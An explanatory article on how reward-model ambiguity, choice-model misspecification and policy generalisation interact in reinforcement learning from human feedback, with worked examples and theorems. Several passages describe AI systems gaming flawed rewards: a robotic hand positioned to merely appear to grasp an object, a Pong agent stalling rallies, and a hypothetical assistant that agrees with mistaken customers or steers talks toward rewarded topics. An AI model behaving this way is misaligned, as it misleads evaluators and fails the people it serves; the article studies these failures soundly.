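# How ambiguity in the reward model and in the policy combine in reinforcement learning from human feedback

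## The two stages of learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as answering a question helpfully or scrambling an egg well. In the first stage, people compare pairs of behaviours, such as two answers to the same question, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives any behaviour a score. In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores highly.

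Researchers had trained simple agents from ratings and rankings for some years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, on video games and simulated robots. The researchers used comparisons because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a many-jointed robot through one. Since then, the method has been used mainly in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, the collection of techniques that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

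### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. Suppose the room warms by one degree each step the heater is on and cools by one degree each step it is off. The definitions below follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023).

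| Term | Meaning | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | States, actions, the odds of each next state, a starting point, a reward function and a discount factor | Temperatures, the heater switch, one degree up or down per step |
| Reward, R(s, a, s′) | A number for one step from state s, through action a, to state s′ | 1 if the step ends between 68 and 72°F, otherwise 0 |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps later counts 0.81 |
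| Return | The discounted sum of rewards along a stretch of behaviour | Three good steps: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| Policy, π | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | Heater on below 70°F, off otherwise |
| Value, V | The expected return from a state under a policy | At 67°F every step ends well, so 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Q-function | The expected return from a given first action, with the policy in charge afterwards | Heater off at 67°F wastes two steps: 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
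| Advantage | Q minus V: the gain or loss from that first action | 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 |

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Lambert describes a simpler setup for language models, in which the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode usually ends after that answer, so there are no later rewards to discount.

### Fitting the reward model

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The contractors marked one clip as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers discarded the pairs marked impossible to compare. The average judgement took three to five seconds.

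To get from such choices to a reward function, one has to assume that there is a reward function behind them. Call it the true reward, R*. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the same assumption into their formal account of the method, and warn that the account departs from reality in several ways. One also needs a choice model, a rule that turns a person's reward function into the probability of preferring one behaviour to another. The usual one is the logistic or Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R̂ for the reward model, σ¹ and σ² for the two segments of behaviour, and G(σ) for the sum of the rewards that R̂ gives to the steps of a segment (its partial return). Then

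P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) = exp G(σ¹) / [exp G(σ¹) + exp G(σ²)] = 1 / (1 + exp[G(σ²) − G(σ¹)]).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the R̂ under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which comes to the same thing:

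loss(R̂) = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ¹ preferred to σ²) + μ₂ log P(σ² preferred to σ¹) ],

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. If the person chose the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; after a tie both are one half. Suppose R̂ puts the first segment one point ahead. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person agreed and 1.31 if the person chose the other, so the fitting procedure pulls the scores towards the choices people made.

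The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding ten points to both changes nothing. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' absolute level. The formula is also a hypothesis about how people judge, and they adjusted it to fit their assumptions about raters. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are. They also left out discounting, which treats raters as indifferent to when in a clip something good happens. Both choices are guesses about how a person gets from a reward to a verdict rather than conclusions from the data, and a wrong guess will distort R̂.

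### Training the policy

The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with R̂ in place of the missing reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the two stages at the same time. The agent acted, people compared clips of its latest behavior, and the reward model and the policy both kept updating. In a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time.

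Two of their results bear on what a reward model has to get right. With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic rater, programmed to prefer whichever clip had more real reward, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. The team's tentative explanation was that R̂ assigned reward to behaviour that usually precedes real reward, which guided learning better. R̂ therefore need not equal R* to produce a good policy. In the other result, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that played the video game Pong without losing points or ever scoring, in volleys that went on indefinitely. The policy did well under the reward model, but that model was incomplete. The team's explanation was that an agent in training keeps moving into new situations, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

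With language models the policy starts out as a competent text generator, and developers want to keep it one. They usually add a penalty for drift, so that training maximises

the average over prompts x of { E[R̂(x, y)] − λ · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)) },

where y is an answer sampled from the policy π, π₀ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the price of moving. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the optimiser from chasing errors in R̂ too far. It does less for unusual situations than one might hope, since developers compute both terms on training prompts, and neither directly constrains the answer to a kind of prompt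 that never came up.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The two-stage version has the advantage that researchers studying what goes wrong can examine R̂.

### Reading a reward off behaviour

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and produces behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell stated the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large practical application to route planning, in which a team used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

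The observer of those trips sees routes but not rewards, and so must assume how the two are linked. If travellers always take the best route, each trip rules out every reward function under which some other route is better. If they choose with some noise, each trip only makes some reward functions more likely than others. Either way, the observer assumes a map from rewards to behaviour and tries to invert it, and Rawat and Rust frame the central difficulty as whether that map has an inverse. In general it does not. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Under the standard model of noisy choice, a reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities also reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Rewards that fit equally well on today's roads can be told apart only when the environment changes, for example if they predict different routes once a bridge closes.

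Fitting R̂ to comparisons is an inference of the same kind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both under one formula, in which a person picks option c from a set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), the sum running over every c′ in C.

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If C holds two segments and β is 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If C holds every path the person could have taken, it describes a demonstration. The paper's example is a robot crossing a room with a rug, whose reward has separate weights for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, that rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether reaching the goal has any value.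 A demonstration also shows this, because the person chose it over all other paths, including ones that miss the goal.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a recent application of the framework, models demonstrations and comparisons differently. It models a demonstrated action by its Q-value, which depends on everything that can follow from it, and a compared trajectory by the rewards along it. The two kinds of evidence may therefore leave different sets of possible rewards. Lambert notes that inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling share a problem statement, but their methods and concerns differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields. This is a fair description of the engineering, but whoever fits R̂ still sees choices, assumes a rule that produced them, and inherits the inverse problem's uncertainty about what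 explains them.

### Three problems in one assistant

Imagine an assistant that helps customers with their home internet. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the more helpful one.

If R̂ gave five extra points to every answer about billing, it would still predict all the raters' choices exactly as before, because raters only compare answers to the same question. This is an example of ambiguity, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues, who prove which changes of this kind various types of data cannot rule out, stress that ambiguity is harmless where every reward that fits leads to the same result. The five points are harmless if the customer sets the topic and gets one answer, because they don't change which billing answer scores highest. But if the assistant holds long conversations and can steer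 them, the extra points reward it for changing the subject to billing.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the choice model and the way people actually choose. Suppose raters compare two stretches of a repair session. In the first, the assistant restores the connection after three pointless restarts. In the second, it makes every sensible check, but the stretch ends just before the repair. If most of the reward lies in a working connection, a choice model based on partial return predicts that raters will prefer the first. Raters who judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones, may well prefer the second. If they do, the fitted R̂ will assign reward to the checks themselves, and a policy trained on it could gain reward by checking forever. Raters can also misjudge what they cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand, trained on people's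 judgements of flat images, that learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

With ambiguity alone, R* remains among the candidates no matter how many comparisons are collected. But if the model is misspecified, the data may rule out R*, and more comparisons then increase confidence in a wrong reward function.

Now suppose that R̂ scores every possible answer correctly. In the training conversations, customers who suggest a cause are always right, so a policy that works out the cause and a policy that confirms whatever the customer suspects give the same answers and earn the same score. The two policies give different answers when a customer blames the router for a damaged cable in the street. R̂ would give the confirming answer a lower score, but training is over, so R̂ no longer affects what the assistant does. This is the policy gap, the difference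 between what the reward model rewards and what the trained policy does in situations where it had little or no training. Its best-known form is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal.

A real assistant has passed through both stages and may have all three problems at once. Their effects on the final policy don't simply add up. If R̂ gives five extra points for billing, this does no harm when every training conversation lasts one turn, because the policy can't gain by changing the subject. Other faults reinforce one another. Suppose R̂ overrates agreement with customers, and the training conversations contain no mistaken customers. Reviewers who check the training answers will find nothing wrong. If the developers then correct only R̂, the policy still gets no practice with mistaken customers. If they only add mistaken customers to the conversations,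 R̂ rewards the assistant for agreeing with them.

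## What comparisons reveal when the choice model is right

Suppose people choose exactly as the choice model predicts and answer unlimited comparisons, so that developers learn the true probability of every choice. This is unrealistic, but it rules out misspecification and scarce data, so any remaining uncertainty about R* is due to ambiguity. The amount of ambiguity depends on what people compare and how noisily they choose, and whether it matters depends on how developers plan to use the reward.

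### Two ways of sorting rewards

Skalse and colleagues group all possible reward functions for a given set of states and actions in two ways. The first grouping depends on the data source, and puts two reward functions together if they would produce the same data. A learner with unlimited data can find the group that contains R*, but has no grounds for choosing among its members. The second grouping depends on how the reward will be used. If developers want an optimal policy, two reward functions belong together when the same policies are optimal under both.

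Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for the result that developers would compute from it. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, all the rewards that the data cannot separate must favour the same policy. Suppose the data cannot separate three rewards for the thermostat, and all three favour switching the heater on below 70°F. Then it makes no difference which one the learner picks. But if a fourth reward also fits the data and favours leaving the heater off, the learner may pick that one and let the house get cold.

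The same test ranks data sources, since a source that sorts rewards into finer groups is less ambiguous. It also shows that further computation can't recover a lost distinction. If two rewards have the same Q-function, for example, nothing computed from it, including a policy, can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two sources is finer than the other, having both leaves less ambiguity than having either alone. But they also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach as Skalse and colleagues, first finding the rewards that produce the same comparisons and then working out which guarantees still hold.

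### Shaping and redistribution

Much of the ambiguity takes one of two forms. Potential shaping gives each state s a score Φ(s), with zero for states in which the task has ended, and changes the reward of a step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a traveller can either go straight home for a reward of 8, or stop at a shop for 0 and then go home for 10. The returns are 8 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so stopping is better by 1. Now suppose we give the starting point a score of 3, the shop 5 and home 0, and change the reward for each trip by adding γ times the score of the place the traveller reaches and subtracting the score of the place they leave. The reward for going straight home becomes 8 − 3 = 5, the reward for going to the shop becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, and the reward for going home from the shop becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The returns are now 5 and 1.5 + 0.9 × 5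 = 6. All three rewards have changed, but stopping is still better by 1.

The shop's score cancels because it is added when the traveller arrives and subtracted when the traveller leaves. Shaping therefore changes the return of a complete trajectory from state s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever happens along the way. It changes the return of a fragment that stops in state sₙ after n steps by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the fragment stops, so comparisons of fragments can reveal shaping that comparisons of whole trajectories cannot.

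Successor redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose restarting a router restores the connection half the time, and R* assigns 4 to a restored connection and 0 to a dead one, for an average of 2. A reward function that assigns −8 to the restored connection and 12 to the dead one also averages 2. It ranks the two outcomes in the opposite order from R*, but it gives restarting the same expected reward, so an agent that maximises expected return will restart the router in the same situations.

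Both changes leave the optimal policies the same, as does any change that preserves the best actions in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot detect either one. Skalse and colleagues prove that when people choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage, even unlimited observation determines their reward only up to shaping and redistribution. For a closely related model, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the remaining ambiguity as any change that shifts the scores behind a state's choice probabilities by the same amount for every action.

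### What noise gives away

Comparisons can do better than this, and the table lists what Skalse and colleagues prove about them. A transition is one step from state s through action a to state s′. A fragment is a finite run of transitions. A whole trajectory begins where the task begins and runs on for ever, with zero reward once the task has ended. Noisy choices follow the logistic formula with a known β, while noiseless choices always favour the higher return.

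| What people compare | Choices | What stays open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length (Theorem 3.8) | Noisy | The reward of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Whole trajectories (3.9) | Noisy | Shaping with the same score k at every starting state; the reward of unreachable transitions | Yes, wherever the agent can get to |
| Fragments of any length (3.10) | Noiseless | At least the overall scale and impossible transitions; at most any change that keeps the order of single rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
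| Whole trajectories (3.11) | Noiseless | At least the shaping and transitions of 3.9, and the overall scale | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories (3.12) | Noiseless | Exactly the shaping and transitions of 3.9, and the overall scale | Yes, wherever the agent can get to |

The proof of the first row uses a comparison that nobody would put to a rater. A fragment of zero steps has a return of zero. Set it against a single step with reward R, and a person will prefer the step with probability P = exp(βR) / (1 + exp(βR)). Solving for the reward gives

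R = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

If β is 1 and people prefer the step 88% of the time, its reward is about 2. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function. Comparing every whole trajectory with a single reference trajectory recovers almost as much. The choice frequencies then give every difference in return, but the constant k remains because the reference trajectory's return is unknown.

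Mistakes in comparisons are informative because their frequency depends on how much better one option is than the other. If someone always picks the better option, their choices reveal only how the options rank. If they err more often when the options are close in value, their error rates also reveal the size of the gaps.

How much the order of preferences alone reveals about the reward depends on the environment. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an agent can repeat either of two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, one step of the second action is worth 1.9, the same as two steps of the first. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale unknown. In another example, the agent receives one positive reward followed only by zeros, and any positive value for that reward gives the same order. Comparing lotteries, which are probability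 distributions over trajectories, solves this problem without relying on the person's mistakes, because preferences at different odds reveal the relative sizes of differences in value. The last row adapts von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result that preferences among gambles determine a utility function up to its scale and an added constant.

The advantage of noisy choices depends on knowing the exact form of the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose sensitivity to reward differs from pair to pair and who may also lean towards a default. It proves that any scores can then reproduce any set of choice probabilities. Even without the defaults, any scores that rank the more popular option of each pair higher fit the probabilities, which once again yield only an order. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the noise varies from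 answer to answer, and multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same number changes no choice probability. Two extra labels per answer, on whether it clears each of two fixed thresholds, determine both the rewards and the noise levels. When raters' reliability is unknown and some may answer backwards, even the sign of the reward is in doubt. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that reversing the reward and everyone's reliability together leaves all the predictions unchanged.

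### A safe action and a gamble

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, test the usual choice model, partial return, in a way that is closer to practice. They call a choice model identifiable if every reward function that best fits unlimited comparisons of equally long segments has the same optimal policies as R*. This is the tolerance test from above for a reward function used to find optimal policies, except that the discount factor may also be unknown. They prove that partial return is not identifiable in three situations.

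Suppose choice is noiseless, so a person always picks the outcome they prefer. An agent must choose between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that brings a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages +0.5 and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, the person prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so comparisons of these outcomes can't show which action the agent should take.

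In principle, noise in people's choices solves this problem. With β at 1, people would mistakenly prefer the safe result to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Unlimited data would therefore distinguish the two values, but no real dataset repeats one comparison that often.

Knox and colleagues also simulated the problem with 3,000 comparisons per task in small grid worlds, where some squares gave a win or a loss with equal probability. They tried four combinations of win and loss, on ten grids each. With noiseless choices, learning from partial return gave near-optimal policies on every grid for two of the combinations and on no grid for the other two. When choices were noisy, one of the failing combinations (a win of 100 and a loss of 1,000) gave near-optimal policies on every grid, but the other (a win of 1,000 and a loss of 50) still gave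 none. The logistic formula produces almost no mistakes about the gamble itself when the stakes are that large, which may be why noise did not help reliably.

Asking about the gamble directly would take far fewer answers. If people compare the safe action with the gamble before anyone knows the outcome (a comparison of lotteries), a single answer separates 11 from 9. A choice model based on regret has the same advantage because it scores the decision, not the luck, and Knox and colleagues prove that it passes their test with or without noise.

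The test itself is all or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that Skalse and colleagues' criterion is hard to check outside simple cases, and that it treats a trivial difference between candidate rewards like a disastrous one. They propose to measure the damage and to deploy whatever makes the worst case least bad, which means solving

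min over x of [ max over r in F of L(r, x) ].

F is the set of rewards that fit the data, x is what the developers deploy, such as a policy, and L(r, x) is what they would lose by deploying x if r were the true reward. Suppose they know only that the win in the gamble is worth between 0 and 20. Always playing safe loses 5 points on average if the win is worth 20, and always gambling loses 5 on average if it is worth 0. Choosing between the two by coin toss limits the average loss to 2.5 in either case. Developers usually fit one reward from F and optimise for it, which here risks losing the full 5 without warning.

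This improves on a yes-or-no answer, but the guarantee holds only if F contains R*, which it may not if the choice model is wrong. It also cannot solve every problem, because even the best worst case may be too bad to accept. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one given policy is than another.

### The price of a step

Partial return also has a flaw that noise does not fix. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the partial return of an n-step segment by n × c. If both segments have n steps, these increases cancel, so the choice probabilities don't change.

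Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the optimal policies if the task always lasts the same number of steps. But it can change them in the many tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal, so that it ought to hurry. If 2 is added to the reward of each step, the agent earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* calls an added constant harmless because only differences in reward enter the choice model. That is a good reason to expect the same predictions about choices, but not the same optimal policies, because the effect on policies depends on whether the agent collects the constant once or at every step.

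Developers have to choose the constant, and they often do so without stating their assumptions. Rescaling rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, would turn a reward of −1 per step into 0, and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. Another common practice is to make every episode the same length. This removes the problem by changing the task, and Knox and colleagues advise researchers who do it to explain what bias it introduces.

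Their own remedy is to set the reward after the end of a task to zero and to include segments in which the task ends early. If one three-step segment reaches the goal after a single step, it gains only c while the other gains 3c, so the constant no longer cancels. The effect is also large with human raters. Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a delivery game and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is no better than random. When they split the choices, including those with early endings, into five or ten parts, partial return produced a near-optimal policy from every part. When they removed the pairs with early endings, the policy that partial return learned from all the remaining choices scored −12.7, against 0.999 for the regret model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly reports that adding synthetic comparisons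 to counter the constant shift made near-optimal policies more frequent in all of its datasets.

The remedy itself assumes that people attach no value to the time after a task ends. If finishing early frees the agent for other useful work, they may well value that time, and it would then be wrong to set its value to zero.

These results differ from the first row of the table because the two papers allow different fragment lengths. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the reward of every possible step. They allow fragments of any length, including zero steps, so adding c to every reward changes how often people prefer one step to none. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, where adding c changes both totals by the same amount and leaves preferences unchanged. They prove that such comparisons may not even reveal whether the agent should finish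 its task. For whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues fix the reward of a finished task at zero, which amounts to the remedy just described. If a task never ends, comparisons don't determine the constant, but it is harmless. With γ at 0.9, adding 2 to every step adds 20 to every trajectory, which is potential shaping with a score of −20 in every state. Skalse and colleagues leave open how a minimum or maximum fragment length would affect their results. Knox and colleagues' examples answer part of that question, and their result is more relevant for anyone who shows raters clips of equal length.

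When choices are noiseless, comparing segments of a fixed length can also fail to show which policy is best. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly, for a reward of −10, or by a two-step detour. The detour is better if the reward for each of its steps is −4, and worse if it is −6. But in both cases, people who compare single steps will prefer either step of the detour to the direct exit. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such an example for any segment length.

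Their remaining case is one-step segments with an unknown discount factor. The return of each segment is just its immediate reward, so the comparisons provide no information about γ. But an agent choosing between 1 point now and 2 points two steps later should wait if γ is 0.9 (0.81 × 2 = 1.62) and should not wait if γ is 0.6 (0.36 × 2 = 0.72). Skalse and colleagues take γ as given, so this problem does not arise in their theorems.

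### One offset per prompt

With language models, segments are usually one step long, and not knowing the discount does no harm if the episode ends with the answer. But the reward model is still ambiguous, because adding any function f(x) of the prompt x to it, as with the five extra points for billing, doesn't change any predicted choice between answers to that prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind the method of that name, proves that the optimal policy doesn't change either. Under the usual training objective, with its penalty λ for drifting from the starting model π₀, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

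π₀(y | x) · exp(R̂(x, y) / λ).

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every answer to x by the same factor, exp(f(x)/λ), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. For example, if two answers are equally likely under the starting model and score 2 and 1, with λ = 1, their weights are in the ratio 7.39 to 2.72, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both scores makes the ratio 1,097 to 403, which gives the same probabilities. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the result to other choice models that depend only on differences in reward, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves it for training that rewards variety in the answers instead of closeness to a starting model.

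This offset is a case of potential shaping. The answer ends the episode and the end state has zero potential, so shaping with Φ(x) = −f(x) adds exactly f(x) to the reward. Every prompt can have its own constant here, but the table allows only one constant k for all starting states because, in its setting, people also compare trajectories that start in different states.

The equivalence fails if the conversation continues. The next prompt x′ is then not an end state, so shaping would have to add f(x) − γf(x′), where the second term cancels the offset the assistant will receive at x′. The comparisons don't put that term into R̂, so the points for billing do harm once the assistant can steer the conversation. Offsets can also cause problems within a single turn. If a developer compares scores across prompts to find the questions the assistant answers worst, the differences may reflect only the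 offsets.

### When the environment changes

Everything in the table assumes that the policy will act in the environment that produced the data. If a new router model restarts successfully 90% of the time, restarting it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 under R*. Under the backwards reward, which gives −8 for a connection and 12 for none, restarting is worth 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 12 = −6. The two rewards matched exactly on the old routers, but if doing nothing is worth 0, the better action with the new model is to restart under R* and to do nothing under the backwards reward.

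Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily wrong (Theorem 4.2). Given any true reward and any two environments, suppose we choose any number for each state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between the environments. Some redistribution of the true reward then has the right averages in the old environment and the chosen numbers as its averages in the new one. For instance, a reward of −125.5 for a connection and 129.5 for no connection makes restarting worth −100 on average with the new routers, while the average with the old routers is still 2. The proof solves two linear equations for each such action, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

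The theorem applies to every data source that cannot rule out successor redistribution. These sources include the Q-function and anything computed from it, such as the behaviour of optimal agents and of agents that are noisily rational in the ways that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes. Behaviour is therefore a poor basis for predicting what people would want in a changed environment. The theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments or whole trajectories, because raters see which outcome occurred. For example, a rater who wants a working connection will prefer a clip in which it works to one in which it stays dead. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot rule out potential shaping, but this is not an obstacle because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

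The theorem also does not apply if we assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Reward then cannot be redistributed across next states, and the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. This assumption suits a reward model that scores an answer to a prompt, but not customers who care whether the connection comes back.

Comparisons do not determine the reward of transitions that are possible in a new environment but were impossible or unreachable in the old one. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity a mask. In the old environment it is the most harmless kind of ambiguity, because no behaviour there depends on it. But suppose the old routers always kept their settings through a restart and the new ones sometimes lose them. No rater has seen a restart that wiped the settings, so R̂ may assign it −100 or +100 without contradicting any of the raters' choices. The number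 depends on how the fitting algorithm generalises from other steps, and neither a correct choice model nor unlimited data from the old routers will improve it.

Real datasets leave far more of the reward undetermined than the theory does, because people compare only a small part of what is possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only in the region they cover. If no rater has seen a certain kind of answer from a language model, the comparisons don't determine its reward, much as they don't determine the reward for a step that the environment rules out. But the policy can produce that kind of answer as soon as training favors it. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data in several environments, because a step that is impossible in one may be common in another, and a second set of outcome probabilities leaves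 fewer ways to redistribute reward across outcomes.

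## Theory and simulation of a wrong choice model

No simple formula captures exactly how people choose, so every choice model is wrong to some degree. How much this matters depends on how much a small error in the model can change the reward, and on how developers use that reward. Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, where the learner watches someone act, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines the problem broadly enough to include comparisons.

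### Errors that do no harm

Write f(R) for the data that the learner expects from a person with reward function R, and g(R) for the data that such a person really produces. The learner sees g(R*) and looks for an R̂ that explains it, which means that f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for the developers' purpose, so f would be good enough if it were true.
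- f and g differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.
- Whatever data g produces, some reward function explains it under f.
- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The fourth condition provides the guarantee, because R̂ and R* are a pair of this kind.

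Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that makes the definition easier to use. If the first condition holds, f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one and makes some difference to the data. So people may choose as if they had a different reward function, as long as it favours the same policies.

They apply the lemma to several models of a demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. Developers who assume this model and only want an optimal policy will get one as long as the real person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. For example, a traveller might choose the better of two routes 60% of the time when the formula predicts 73%. The developers will underestimate how much better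 that route is but still pick the right one.

If the developers need the whole ranking of policies to be correct, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only in the value of β. A person who is careful in some states and careless in others violates this condition. This is a serious limitation, because trained policies are rarely optimal, and developers need the ranking to choose between two imperfect ones.

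The alternative models are less robust to error. One that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any error. Another common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. It preserves the ranking only if the error is in the weight of the bonus.

All of these guarantees assume that the learner knows the discount factor and the probabilities of each next state. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either can change which policies are optimal, regardless of how the demonstrator's noise works. In 2023, they still expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

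### How a small error grows

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores the effects of potential shaping, successor redistribution and scale, and ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

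The first result covers every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one. For any error in the observed behaviour, however small, there are two almost opposite rewards that produce behaviours differing by less than that error. For example, if β is 1 and one of two actions is better by 0.02, the demonstrator chooses it 50.5% of the time. If it were worse by 0.02, the demonstrator would choose it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred reward. Fixing the overall size of the reward function does not help, because potential shaping can account for nearly all of that size and leave very little for the difference between the actions.

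The harm is sometimes small. If the true difference in reward is 0.02, choosing the wrong action loses only 0.02, although a distance that ignores scale treats it as a complete reversal. The potential loss is greater when people care a lot but choose unreliably. With β at 0.01, a difference of 2 points also produces a 50.5% majority, and the same small error leads to a loss a hundred times as large.

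The second result concerns the discount factor. The traveller from before can go straight home for a reward of 8, or stop at a shop for 0 and then go home for 10. With γ at 0.9 the returns are 8 and 9, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller with β at 1 stops at the shop 73% of the time. A learner that assumes γ is 0.91 could explain the same behaviour with a reward of −901 for reaching the shop and 1,000 for going home from there, since −901 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 9. But under this reward and the true discount factor, the shop route is worth −901 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −1, so the best policy is to go straight home.

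The enormous rewards turn an error of 0.01 into a difference of 10 points. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, can leave the learned reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

They prove the same for errors in the environment's probabilities. If restarting a router works 50% of the time but the learner assumes 51%, and the reward is 492 for a restored connection and −508 for a dead one, the average reward for restarting is 2 under the assumed probability and −8 under the real one.

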